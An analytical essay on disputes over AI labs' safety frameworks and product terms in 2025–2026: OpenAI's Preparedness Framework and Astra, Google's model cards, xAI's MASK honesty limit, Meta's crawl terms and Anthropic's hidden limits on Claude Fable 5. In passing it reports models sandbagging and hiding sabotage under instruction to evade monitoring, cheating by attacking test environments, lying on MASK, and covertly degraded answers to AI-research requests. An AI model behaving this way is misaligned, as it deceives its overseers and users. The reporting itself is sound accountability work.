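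The forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* makes a narrower objection that is harder to answer. OpenAI no longer has to check whether it has built a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests, which the beta framework rated Critical. Campaign rules and misuse investigations may be adequate for ordinary propaganda, but they would do little against such a model. OpenAI could have dropped the lower levels and kept a test for the Critical level.

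People also disagreed about the clause on rivals. If another developer releases or builds a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the overall risk won't rise meaningfully. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic, took the clause as a sign that "none of what they say about AI safety is carved in stone". AI Lab Watch welcomed it, reasoning that lowering safeguards openly would be better than doing so silently, though it did not trust OpenAI to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

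The clause is stricter than the equivalent in Anthropic's version 3.0, which can release Anthropic from a delay when a careless competitor is merely close behind. Its weakness is that OpenAI alone decides whether it has met the conditions.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, said it was useful for companies to publish their thinking, but worried about a "troubling trend" in which they downgrade a risk just as their models approach it. Her description may fit OpenAI's handling of persuasion, but it doesn't fit cybersecurity, which OpenAI kept as a category while lowering the threshold for Critical.

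### GPT-5.3-Codex and a disputed condition

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs code. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The company wasn't certain the model belonged in that category, but wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it could not rule this out and was taking a precautionary approach.

One of Version 2's requirements for a model rated High in cybersecurity is "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend, so these safeguards protect OpenAI from its own model while staff are using it.

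OpenAI did not claim to have met this standard. It had been monitoring its staff's use of such models for five months, but only after the fact. It acknowledged in the system card that this monitoring would not be "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks". It then added a note saying it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said the safeguards were needed only "when High cyber capability occurs 'in conjunction with' long-range autonomy". *Long-range autonomy* is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as those needed for a serious cyberattack, without a person directing them.

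The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating its own framework and therefore SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the complaint five days after the release. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. The group also argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker model already led benchmarks for completing tasks alone. It said that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

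OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance". A spokesperson said that, based on substitute tests and the judgement of OpenAI's own experts, the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities". Nathan Calvin of Encode read the documents and wrote, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me." He thought OpenAI was claiming ambiguity to avoid admitting that it had not followed its plan.

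### Testing the two readings

In version 2, the words "in conjunction with" appear in the table column that describes the risks of a High model. One listed risk is that a model able to get around OpenAI's controls could, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", undermine the company's defences against every other risk. The requirement, in the next column, does not include this condition.

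OpenAI's reading is still plausible. The passage on autonomy is the only explanation in that row for why a model that is good at hacking should need safeguards against misalignment, and it is natural to interpret a rule by the reason given for it. The ambiguity also predates 2026. Soon after version 2 appeared, AI Lab Watch wrote in a footnote that the safeguards might apply only to models with long-range autonomy, and added, "it's not clear."

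The framework's separate table on long-range autonomy also favours the Midas Project. It lists a misalignment safeguards report as the response when a model is High in any tracked category. If the cybersecurity rule also applied only to autonomous models, it would largely repeat that entry. OpenAI could answer that the table gives only "potential" responses, while the cybersecurity rule is firm.

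The appendix on misalignment is harder for OpenAI to explain. It lists several ways to show that a model is safe enough, including "Lack of Autonomous Capability", which OpenAI can use if its evaluations show that the model can't act alone. If the safeguards were required only for models that can act alone, no model that needed them could qualify for this option. The option makes sense only if models without this ability also have to meet the standard, even if they can meet it easily.

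Under the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI had to show that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, whereas under OpenAI's reading, it could go ahead unless it found that the model had this ability. OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust tests of long-range autonomy, so it could hardly have met the Midas Project's stricter standard.

OpenAI was also cautious about cybersecurity but not about autonomy. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that out, but treated it as lacking autonomy because it had no evidence of autonomy. The two abilities overlap a great deal. The definition of High in cybersecurity includes automating cyber operations from start to finish, which is close to the framework's own example of long-range autonomy.

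The test results were mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with 8 for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that this suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". US government testers saw the model make progress over tens of hours of work. But it failed every challenge in an outside company's test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks, and it did not complete the simulations with the toughest defences.

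On balance, the text supports the Midas Project, though less plainly than Calvin suggested. OpenAI deserves some credit for volunteering both the note and the weakness of its monitoring, since outsiders would otherwise have had much less evidence. But it had ten months to clarify a sentence that a critic had already found unclear, and it announced its preferred interpretation only on the day it needed to rely on it.

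In the note, OpenAI reinterpreted version 2 without editing it and promised to make the meaning "more explicit in future versions". SB 53 requires companies to justify changes to their frameworks, but that requirement may not apply when a company keeps the text and announces what it meant.

Only California's attorney general can sue under the law. A representative told Nolan that the attorney general's office was committed to enforcing it, but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

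### The Frontier Governance Framework

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices meet new laws. This document is now OpenAI's official framework under the California law and its public summary under the European Union's Code of Practice. OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices beyond what the law requires.

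OpenAI therefore has an arrangement like the one critics attacked Anthropic for. When the Midas Project complained in February, it could treat the Preparedness Framework as the document OpenAI had to follow. Someone making the same complaint today would probably first have to show that the promise also appears in the Frontier Governance Framework. The two documents overlap, so this may often be possible.

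### Astra and the duty to halt

OpenAI says that Astra played no part in the Hugging Face hack of summer 2026. But on 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity.

For a Critical model, version 2 requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Version 2 doesn't define that standard. It describes safeguards only for High models, and OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical.

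| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | How it fits version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security controls | Less than a full halt, since other work on Astra continued |
| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold | Closer to a halt, but some Astra training had resumed |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra | Allowed if the new controls amount to a Critical standard |
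| 1 September | Declared Astra Critical and its safeguards sufficient for release | The expected update to the framework had not come first |
| 3 September | Released Astra | Outsiders had no published Critical standard to check it against |

OpenAI has a reasonable defence of the first step. On 7 August it had decided only that Astra might be Critical. The instruction also requires OpenAI to specify a standard but doesn't require it to publish that standard, so the company could argue that its new controls were the standard and that it had stopped all the work that didn't meet it.

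The defence has two weaknesses. In February, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule out that the model had reached that threshold. If it had applied the same caution in August, the duty to halt would have started immediately. OpenAI also wrote on 18 August that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements over the preceding weeks, which suggests that it was still working out the details while some development continued. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would "slow down" development as the framework required, but the framework requires OpenAI to "halt" it.

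Part of this problem would not have come up under the beta, which explicitly allowed "safety-enhancing development" to continue on a Critical model. OpenAI says it prioritized safety and alignment work when it moved Astra projects into more secure environments. Version 2 has no exception for safety work, although stopping all safety research on a dangerous model would make little sense.

### What the pauses covered

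OpenAI gave a fuller account on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The two-week pause applied to *reinforcement learning* (a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward) on OpenAI's latest models intended for release. OpenAI later wrote that the pause followed the Hugging Face incident. The pause was therefore not simply a response to the Critical threshold, and it shouldn't count as proof that the framework's instruction worked.

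The slowdown still disrupted OpenAI's work, and a significant number of Astra projects remained paused on 18 August. The company estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the models being monitored. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that OpenAI might be the first leading developer to publicly slow a model because of its hacking ability.

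These sacrifices make OpenAI's August statements more credible, but they don't show what the company would have done if the new controls had taken a year to build instead of a few weeks.

### Whether Astra had crossed the threshold

On 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company said it now believed that Astra met the Critical threshold. A model can meet it in either of two ways:

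1. It can find and exploit *zero-days*, flaws that the software's makers don't know about, in many well-protected critical systems without human help.
2. It can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

Most of the evidence OpenAI published concerns the first. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. The model might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two zero-days. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a protected web browser and took full control of a protected operating system.

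A browser and an operating system are arguably not "many" critical systems, but both are very widely used, and OpenAI presumably did not describe every test. Declaring Astra Critical also brought OpenAI delays and restrictions, which makes exaggeration less likely, although the label is also an advertisement for the model's capabilities.

The unannounced 2025 edit affects how Astra is classified. Under the beta, Astra would have had to find and exploit flaws across all software projects to meet the first condition, and OpenAI's evidence falls far short of showing this. The wording of the second condition has barely changed, so Astra might have qualified under that one. But OpenAI could have argued much more easily that the model was only High.

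### The release

OpenAI judged in the same post that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks that they could cheat on by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of tests run without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

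OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. It warned that the safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The beta framework might also have permitted this release, because it listed restricting access to trusted users as a possible safeguard, but OpenAI would have had to lower the model's risk rating from critical to medium.

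The results on misalignment are less reassuring than the test scores suggest. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, disclosed that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests undetected and sometimes hide sabotage. OpenAI therefore relies mainly on its finding that Astra is better behaved. AI Lab Watch had warned in 2025 that tests of behaviour can't provide strong evidence on this point, because a model might behave well during tests and differently afterwards.

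OpenAI has since moved some way towards that view. On 9 September it revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to say that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It lists this and later revisions by date at the top of the card, so readers can see that it added the caution six days after the release.

In the card, OpenAI also returned to the rule disputed in February. It wrote that the framework required internal safeguards "given Astra's cyber capabilities and ability to act autonomously". By citing both abilities, OpenAI kept to its own reading of the rule, though either reading would require safeguards for Astra.

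### The promised rewrite

In its 18 August post, OpenAI wrote that it needed a broader approach and would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards throughout training and release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the rewrite was already under way. OpenAI told reporters that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face breach. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of "an incredible feeling of urgency" to prepare for similar progress elsewhere. The post cites the breach and Astra's abilities as the two developments that made the work more urgent, so the breach was at least part of the reason.

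OpenAI does not appear to have published a version 3 by early December 2026. On 16 November, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would begin evaluating the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of OpenAI's models from inside the company. This could restore some of the independent checking that OpenAI promised in the beta and dropped in version 2. Two days later, *Managing frontier AI risk* described OpenAI's safeguards from research to public release.

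Neither post substitutes for a revised framework, which would set out what OpenAI must do when a model crosses a threshold. Until OpenAI publishes one, it is developing Critical models under a framework it expected to replace before it had such models. That framework still contains the sentence OpenAI called ambiguous in February.

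## Exemptions claimed at release by Google and xAI

OpenAI announced how it interpreted an unclear clause on the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Google and xAI have also released models that their published commitments seemed to cover, then gave reasons for treating those releases as exceptions. The evidence comes from release dates, replies to reporters and *model cards*, the two companies' name for system cards.

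### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the "experimental" label

On 25 March 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental free for anyone to use. *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline of the dispute by the campaign group PauseAI, says it was arguably the most capable model any company had released and that Google published nothing about its safety tests.

Google gave two explanations in two days for releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. On 2 April, a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report with model cards was "forthcoming". On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that there was no card because Google considered the model an "experimental" release. The first explanation suggests that the card was late, and the second that it wasn't due yet. Both statements could be true if Google planned to publish the card when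 the experiment ended. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported on 9 April that the card had still not appeared. OpenAI had also released Deep Research weeks before publishing its system card.

Critics said the missing card appeared to break promises Google had made to the White House in 2023 and in a voluntary code of conduct that October. In May, Google said a more detailed "technical report" would follow once the final version was fully available. In August, British legislators accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust over the delay and objected that Google had mentioned outside testers without naming them. PauseAI argued in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* that the release broke the promises Google made in Seoul.

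Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those from Seoul. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) quotes a spokesperson as saying that Google's models undergo checks by the UK's AI Security Institute and others, and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". In April, Google had not answered Fortune's direct questions about the institute. In August, it said that the institute had been involved, but not whether the institute had tested the model before the public could use it.

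Google's best argument is that an experimental model may change within weeks, so a card written in March could soon describe a version nobody was using. The Seoul commitments also set no deadline for reporting on each model, although companies agreed in them to be open about how they apply their frameworks. But the "experimental" label did not limit who could use Gemini 2.5 Pro, and someone looking for help with a weapon could get the same answers from it whatever Google called it.

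A promise to publish a card "on the first day the public can use a model, whatever we call the release" would have settled the question. Google has since adopted a similarly broad definition of release for testing, but not for publishing cards. In the glossary of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind counts any release outside Google as an external deployment, and calls one low-risk only if it is small, private and restricted to particular groups. A free public release would not count as low-risk, but Google could still test such a model and publish the card weeks later.

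### The Deep Think update of February 2026

Deep Think is a Gemini mode for difficult reasoning problems. On 12 February 2026, Google released "a major upgrade" to it for AI Ultra subscribers. The announcement, Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, did not mention a new underlying model or any safety tests. The updated mode scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro.

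Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), version 3.0 of which was in force at the time, required a further risk assessment of any new version of a model with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The ARC-AGI-2 comparison may exaggerate the improvement, because it sets a specialised reasoning mode against the standard Gemini 3 Pro rather than the previous Deep Think. But there were large gains elsewhere too. The score on problems from the 2025 International Math Olympiad rose from 14.3 to 81.5 per cent, although the score on a test of understanding images and text barely changed. Google would have struggled to argue that the increase in performance was immaterial.

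Google made a different argument when the Midas Project asked whether it had published new risk evaluations. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think was running on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google had published a safety report on Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. When asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had run further safety tests and that these showed the model was "safe to launch".

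Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February (Constellation Research, *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro*, 2026), with its own model card. Gallagher inferred that the updated Deep Think had been running on "an entirely new model" and that users had apparently had access to that model for seven days before Google announced it. Google's own pages support most, but not all, of this.

| Claim | How well established | Evidence |
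|---|---|---|
| The updated Deep Think ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro or something very close to it | Almost certain | In Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, the company called the model "the upgraded core intelligence" behind the previous week's update. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* lists the 84.6 per cent score under that name |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro was an entirely new model | Doubtful | According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), it is "based on Gemini 3 Pro". The card refers readers to the older model's card for the architecture and training data |
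| Google tested Deep Think on Gemini 3.1 Pro for severe risks | Reported by Google | The card describes a "full evaluation" that focused on Deep Think mode |
| Google finished those tests before 12 February | Unknown | The card gives only the month. The spokesperson's words "safe to launch" suggest some earlier testing, but not necessarily these tests |

The spokesperson's reply about the older model was therefore at most loosely true, because Google had developed Gemini 3.1 Pro from Gemini 3 Pro. Someone who heard it would probably have thought Deep Think used the same model Google had assessed in November.

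Google's best defence is that version 3.0 also exempted it from repeating steps "where a previous risk assessment is still appropriate". Google could have run some quick tests, found that the new version of the model was no closer to a dangerous threshold, and relied on the November assessment, which would make the spokesperson's two answers consistent. The framework also required Google only to assess the model, not to publish the assessment before release.

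The results on the card partly support this defence. The model stayed below all of Google's critical capability levels, its name for capability thresholds. It was better at hacking than Gemini 3 Pro, but Deep Think mode did not improve that ability. On a set of AI research tasks, however, its average score rose from 1.04 to 1.27 times the human baseline. It also almost always solved three situational awareness tests that no other model had solved consistently. These test what a model can work out about its circumstances, including how it is being overseen. The results would have been useful to outsiders on 12 February.

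Google had also published a separate card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August 2025. According to The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks*, Google did a full safety review because the model differed from earlier ones, so it had assessed the mode separately before.

Google could have prevented the dispute by promising that, with each updated model it released, it would name the version it had tested and publish either new results or its reasons for relying on old ones. Instead, in April 2026, it rewrote the clause in a way that makes a similar exemption easier to defend. In version 3.0, Google explained that it reassessed improved models because a material change might undermine its case that the risks were acceptable. In version 3.1, it turned this explanation into an extra condition, so an improved model now needs a full assessment only if Google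 also believes the improvement could undermine that case.

Version 3.1 also treats two model versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run, though Google still promises some testing of new versions. In the changelog, Google described these edits only as "more detail on our risk management process" and a new glossary. The revision did strengthen other parts of the framework. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, notes that Google now tracks some risks earlier and has raised its security standard for models that people could misuse.

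### xAI's limit on lying

xAI's first framework contained a large exemption of its own. In a draft dated 10 February 2025, xAI (2025) wrote that it expected the rules to apply to "future models not currently in development", and that it planned to publish an update within three months. A second draft, ten days later, repeated both statements. The update came on 20 August, about three months later than xAI had planned and six months after the Seoul deadline.

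The August framework had no exemption for models already in development. To be deployed, a model had to have "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK" (xAI, 2025). The document had only one other numerical limit, which was that a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry.

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) introduced a test that separates lying from being wrong. The tester asks a model a neutral question to find out what it believes, then puts it in a situation that gives it a reason to lie. For example, the model might say, when asked neutrally, that a toy has been recalled. If it then denies the recall while playing the manufacturer's press officer, it has lied. If it had wrongly believed that there was no recall, the same denial would only be a mistake.

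xAI counts the share of questions on which a model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it. The remaining share is not an honesty rate, because it can include questions that the model dodged or on which it had no consistent belief.

| Model | Published figure | Lying or honesty? | Below one half? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | Lying, according to its model card | No |
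| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 47% | Lying, according to Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* | Yes |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 63% | Lying, according to the same page | No |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 49% | Almost certainly lying | Yes, just |

Gallagher calls the last figure, 49 per cent, an "honesty rate" but also describes it as "just below the threshold". The threshold is a limit on lying, so the second description makes sense only if the figure is a rate of lying. xAI also states both its rule and the result for Grok Code Fast 1 as rates of dishonesty. LLM Stats' *MASK* scores Grok 4.1 Thinking at 0.510, which would be consistent with the site subtracting 0.49 from 1 so that higher scores are better.

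Grok 4.1 Thinking passed narrowly. If xAI used 1,000 questions, the size of the public set, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 3 percentage points, so the test could not reliably distinguish 49 per cent from 50. The rule had no safety margin for this error.

### Whether a coding model was exempt

The *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) is dated 26 August, six days after the framework. In its launch post, xAI wrote that it had "quietly released" the model the week before under the codename "sonic" and had deployed several versions in response to feedback. People were therefore using the model at about the time xAI published the rule. The 71.9 per cent figure comes from the final version, not the earlier ones.

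According to Gallagher, xAI's justification was that the threshold didn't apply to a coding model. But on the card, xAI wrote that the model was "intended for agentic coding applications", that it did not expect wide use as a general assistant, and that the results therefore "do not currently pose serious concerns". It did not mention the threshold or claim an exemption from it. Earlier on the card, xAI acknowledged that people could use the model for general chat and gave this as its reason for running most of the tests it had run on Grok 4.

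xAI could have drawn a better argument from the framework than the one on the card. According to the framework's section on deployment, the benefits of releasing a model in some "modality and/or type of release" may outweigh the risks shown by a particular benchmark. A coding model for developers could be such a release. xAI also ran MASK without the coding software that normally surrounds the model, so the result may not show how often the model lies while programming.

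But xAI did not cite this clause or explain on the card why the benefits outweighed the risk. The framework's example was a hacking model released to "certain trusted parties", while Grok Code Fast 1 was available through outside partners and xAI's interface for businesses. Gallagher writes that loss of control is arguably a greater danger with models that act on their own, as coding agents do. A coding agent that falsely reports that its program passed every test could do real damage, but the card contains no test of honesty in that setting.

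Grok 4 Fast is not a specialised coding model, yet its rate without reasoning was also above the limit. The rule did not specify which mode had to pass, though xAI could reply that only the rate with reasoning counted.

The post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophic misalignment. If that is right, releasing Grok Code Fast 1 may not have been especially dangerous, but the limit would have offered little protection even if xAI had followed it.

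xAI could easily have written a clearer rule that required the released version of every model, including coding models, to pass in every mode available to customers. It could have allowed exceptions only if it named the rule it was setting aside and published its reasons before release.

### The threshold disappears

On 30 December 2025, xAI replaced the August document with a framework written to comply with SB 53. The new framework kept the MASK limit word for word, along with the clause about types of release (xAI, 2025). From 1 January 2026, when the law took effect, California could therefore have sued xAI for breaking the limit, although xAI could have used the clause in its defence.

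xAI (2026) dropped the limit in a new framework that took effect on 30 June. It no longer names MASK and refers only to "a set of benchmarks" for judging the risk of losing control of a model. The limit on biology and chemistry questions is gone too, although xAI had written in both earlier versions that it planned to add more thresholds. xAI now promises to go ahead only if it finds the risks "acceptable", a decision that reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

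There is a reasonable case for this change, since a single honesty score is a poor guide to whether people can control a model, and experts can consider evidence that a benchmark misses. The new text also covers more risks and follows the terminology of the EU's Code of Practice. But a model with a 71.9 per cent lying rate would no longer clearly break any published limit. The following month, xAI fell from fourth to seventh place in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which covers much more than this threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that xAI received a failing grade.

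SB 53 requires a company to justify material changes publicly. Removing the only two numerical limits seems to be a material change, but xAI does not appear to have explained in the new framework why it removed them.

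## Product terms withdrawn after complaints

In 2026, Meta and Anthropic changed three sets of product terms after publishers, researchers or business customers objected. In two of the disputes, the company made its first concession about a day after people noticed the terms. In the third, it took months. In all three, the company kept part of what its critics disliked.

### Meta's permission to crawl customers' websites

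Businesses that advertise on Facebook or Instagram, or manage pages there, must accept Meta's commercial terms. On 15 October, Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, reported that Meta planned to introduce new terms on 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Removes AI Scraping Language From Commercial Terms* (2026) quotes the wording. Customers would authorise Meta to "access, index, cache, analyze, collect, retrieve, or crawl" websites associated with their products or services. Meta could then use "any content" from those sites to "provide, develop, improve, research, train, and maintain the integrity of" its products.

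Nieman Lab asked three legal experts to read the terms. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, thought they clearly let Meta train AI on anything on a news publisher's site and might let it use some of that content to compete with the publisher. Meta's general terms list "AI at Meta" among the company's products, which supports that reading. Matt Topic, a media lawyer, wasn't sure a court would enforce the provision but said publishers should assume it would.

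Nearly every news organisation has a Meta business account, and the only way to refuse the terms was to stop using Meta's products for business. Benjamin Sobel, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin, compared this to *tying*, in which a company makes customers accept one thing to get another they need.

Meta said the update only combined terms about crawling that had previously been scattered across several documents. Its spokesman Andy Stone wrote on 16 October that Meta wanted accurate information about products for sale on other websites, and that the update was "not about scraping news sites" (Ortutay and Ciobanu, 2026, *Meta delays new business terms after outcry over potential web scraping*, Associated Press). That purpose is believable, since an advert for shoes should show the current price, but Meta had not limited the permission to shops and product listings, as it could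 have done.

Meta then retreated in four steps, which Tameez (2026), in *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service*, dates.

| Date | What Meta changed | What it kept |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October | Removed "train" and limited its use of the content to "advertising and business products" | The permission to crawl |
| 23 October | Moved the start date to 20 November | The revised wording |
| 28 October | Promised to consult publishers before making changes | The plan for new terms |
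| 5 November | Took down the preview of the terms and paused them indefinitely | Its existing terms |

Accounts of Meta's first step differ. According to Bot Mutiny, The Verge reported that Meta removed the whole sentence on using content on 17 October, two days after the story broke. Heer (2026), in *Meta Revises Its Commercial Terms of Service Again*, quotes a Nieman Lab follow-up that supports Tameez's version, in which Meta edited the sentence on the Friday, a day after the story. Southern (2026), in *Meta Drops Training From Its Crawl Clause And Keeps The Crawl*, also found that the permission to crawl was still there. Meta has taken down the preview, so checking now requires an archived copy.

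Meta called the first edit a clarification, saying the crawling terms had "only applied to our ads and business products". There is some support for this in the original sentence, which ended by referring to products, services and features "provided under these Commercial Terms" and any supplemental terms. That might have excluded a general chatbot. But those words could also describe only the "features", in which case the permission covered every Meta product. The edit removed this ambiguity, so it was useful even if Meta had always meant the narrower version.

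### What publishers could do to Meta

Publishers had little commercial leverage, because many need Facebook and Instagram to reach readers. On 16 October, the News/Media Alliance, which represents American publishers, called the terms "outrageous and probably illegal" (News/Media Alliance, 2026). Courts and regulators had more power. On 28 October, 180 Norwegian media companies won a temporary injunction against the terms, and a Brazilian court issued one too. On 30 October, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority began investigating whether Meta was abusing a dominant position. Senators from both US parties asked Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to withdraw the terms, and the European Commission also raised them with the company.

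Meta removed the word "train" while it still faced mainly bad press and complaints. It paused the terms only after the injunctions and the British investigation, three weeks after the first report. Publicity may therefore have been enough to make Meta change a word, but the threat of legal defeat in several countries probably did more to make it pause the terms.

Throughout the dispute, Meta insisted that it was not changing how it used web crawlers. If so, withdrawing the terms didn't change that either. Maria Pallante, who heads the Association of American Publishers, argued that by asking for permission Meta was "implicitly acknowledging that permission is required". That doesn't quite follow, because lawyers often ask for permission in case they lose an argument they expect to win. Meta had won a copyright case in 2025, but other cases against it were continuing, so it had good reason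 to be cautious.

Meta's reassurance about *robots.txt*, the file that websites use to tell crawlers which pages to avoid, also became weaker. A spokesperson first told Nieman Lab that publishers could use the file to "manage how their content is accessed". After the edit, another spokesperson told The Verge that they could use it to "signal their preferences". The later wording is more accurate, since crawlers can ignore the file, but it describes much less control. The change may have been accidental, but the legal experts had warned that the terms might override these files, and neither spokesperson promised that Meta would always obey them.

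### Anthropic's hidden limits on AI research

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, with extra safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. When Fable detected a request in either of those areas, it openly passed the user to a weaker model.

According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Reverses Claude Restrictions After Research Community's Pushback*, Anthropic wrote in Fable's system card that it would "limit Claude's effectiveness" on requests about developing advanced AI models, such as building the systems used to train large models. Fable would still answer, but less well, and the intervention was "not visible to the user". Someone who asked why a training run kept failing might get a deliberately poor answer, follow it, and conclude that their own idea was bad.

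Readers found the paragraph in the 319-page system card within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported criticism from researchers who build open models and from AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden limits "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called them "secret sabotage" and thought they greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety was an excuse for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, warned that the limits would hold back people developing AI for cancer and Alzheimer's research.

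The next day, Anthropic apologised for "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would make the safeguard visible. Willison (2026) reproduces its statement to developers, in which the company promised to start openly sending flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, that week. Customers who connect their own software to Claude would also receive a reason for each refusal.

Anthropic gave separate reasons for restricting this work and for hiding the restriction. In the system card, it argued that enforcing the limit through safeguards "avoids accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". This seems to mean that a written ban would restrain only the people who obeyed it. After the backlash, Anthropic told developers that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because people can probe it for weaknesses. It said a hidden one can be narrower, which had let the company release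 Fable quickly while wrongly flagging very few requests.

These reasons are compatible, but the explanation for the secrecy is less flattering to Anthropic, because the company had put a fast release ahead of telling users what they were getting. It had built visible safeguards for hacking and biology in time for the same release. To its credit, Anthropic disclosed the hidden limits itself, and outsiders might otherwise have taken a long time to find them.

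The reversal changed what happens to a flagged request, not just the wording. Anthropic warned that users might see more harmless requests blocked as a result while it refined the system. But the restriction on AI research remained. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but thought it would be "a whole lot better" to drop this category of refusals. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, had objected that Anthropic could use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, and making the restriction visible doesn't address that objection.

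The critics could hurt Anthropic mostly through its reputation. The company estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, so it probably stood to lose little revenue directly from those requests. However, it had confidentially filed to go public just over a week earlier, and any customer might wonder what else a model was secretly doing badly. Dent (2026), in *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*, remarked that the episode looked bad for a company that prides itself on working closely with academics.

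### The 30-day data retention rule

Fable also came with new rules about customers' data. Some businesses had *zero data retention* agreements, under which Anthropic did not store their prompts or Claude's answers. From 9 June, under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, text from Mythos, Fable and future models of similar ability would be "retained for 30 days for trust and safety purposes". Customers could still have zero retention with other Claude models. The rule did not affect ordinary users, whose conversations Anthropic already kept.

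Anthropic's safety reason was that some attacks become visible only across many requests. An attacker might send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question, hoping that one gets through. Each could look like an isolated oddity, but together they would be obvious. Anthropic said the same was true of larger operations, such as government spying and extortion using stolen data.

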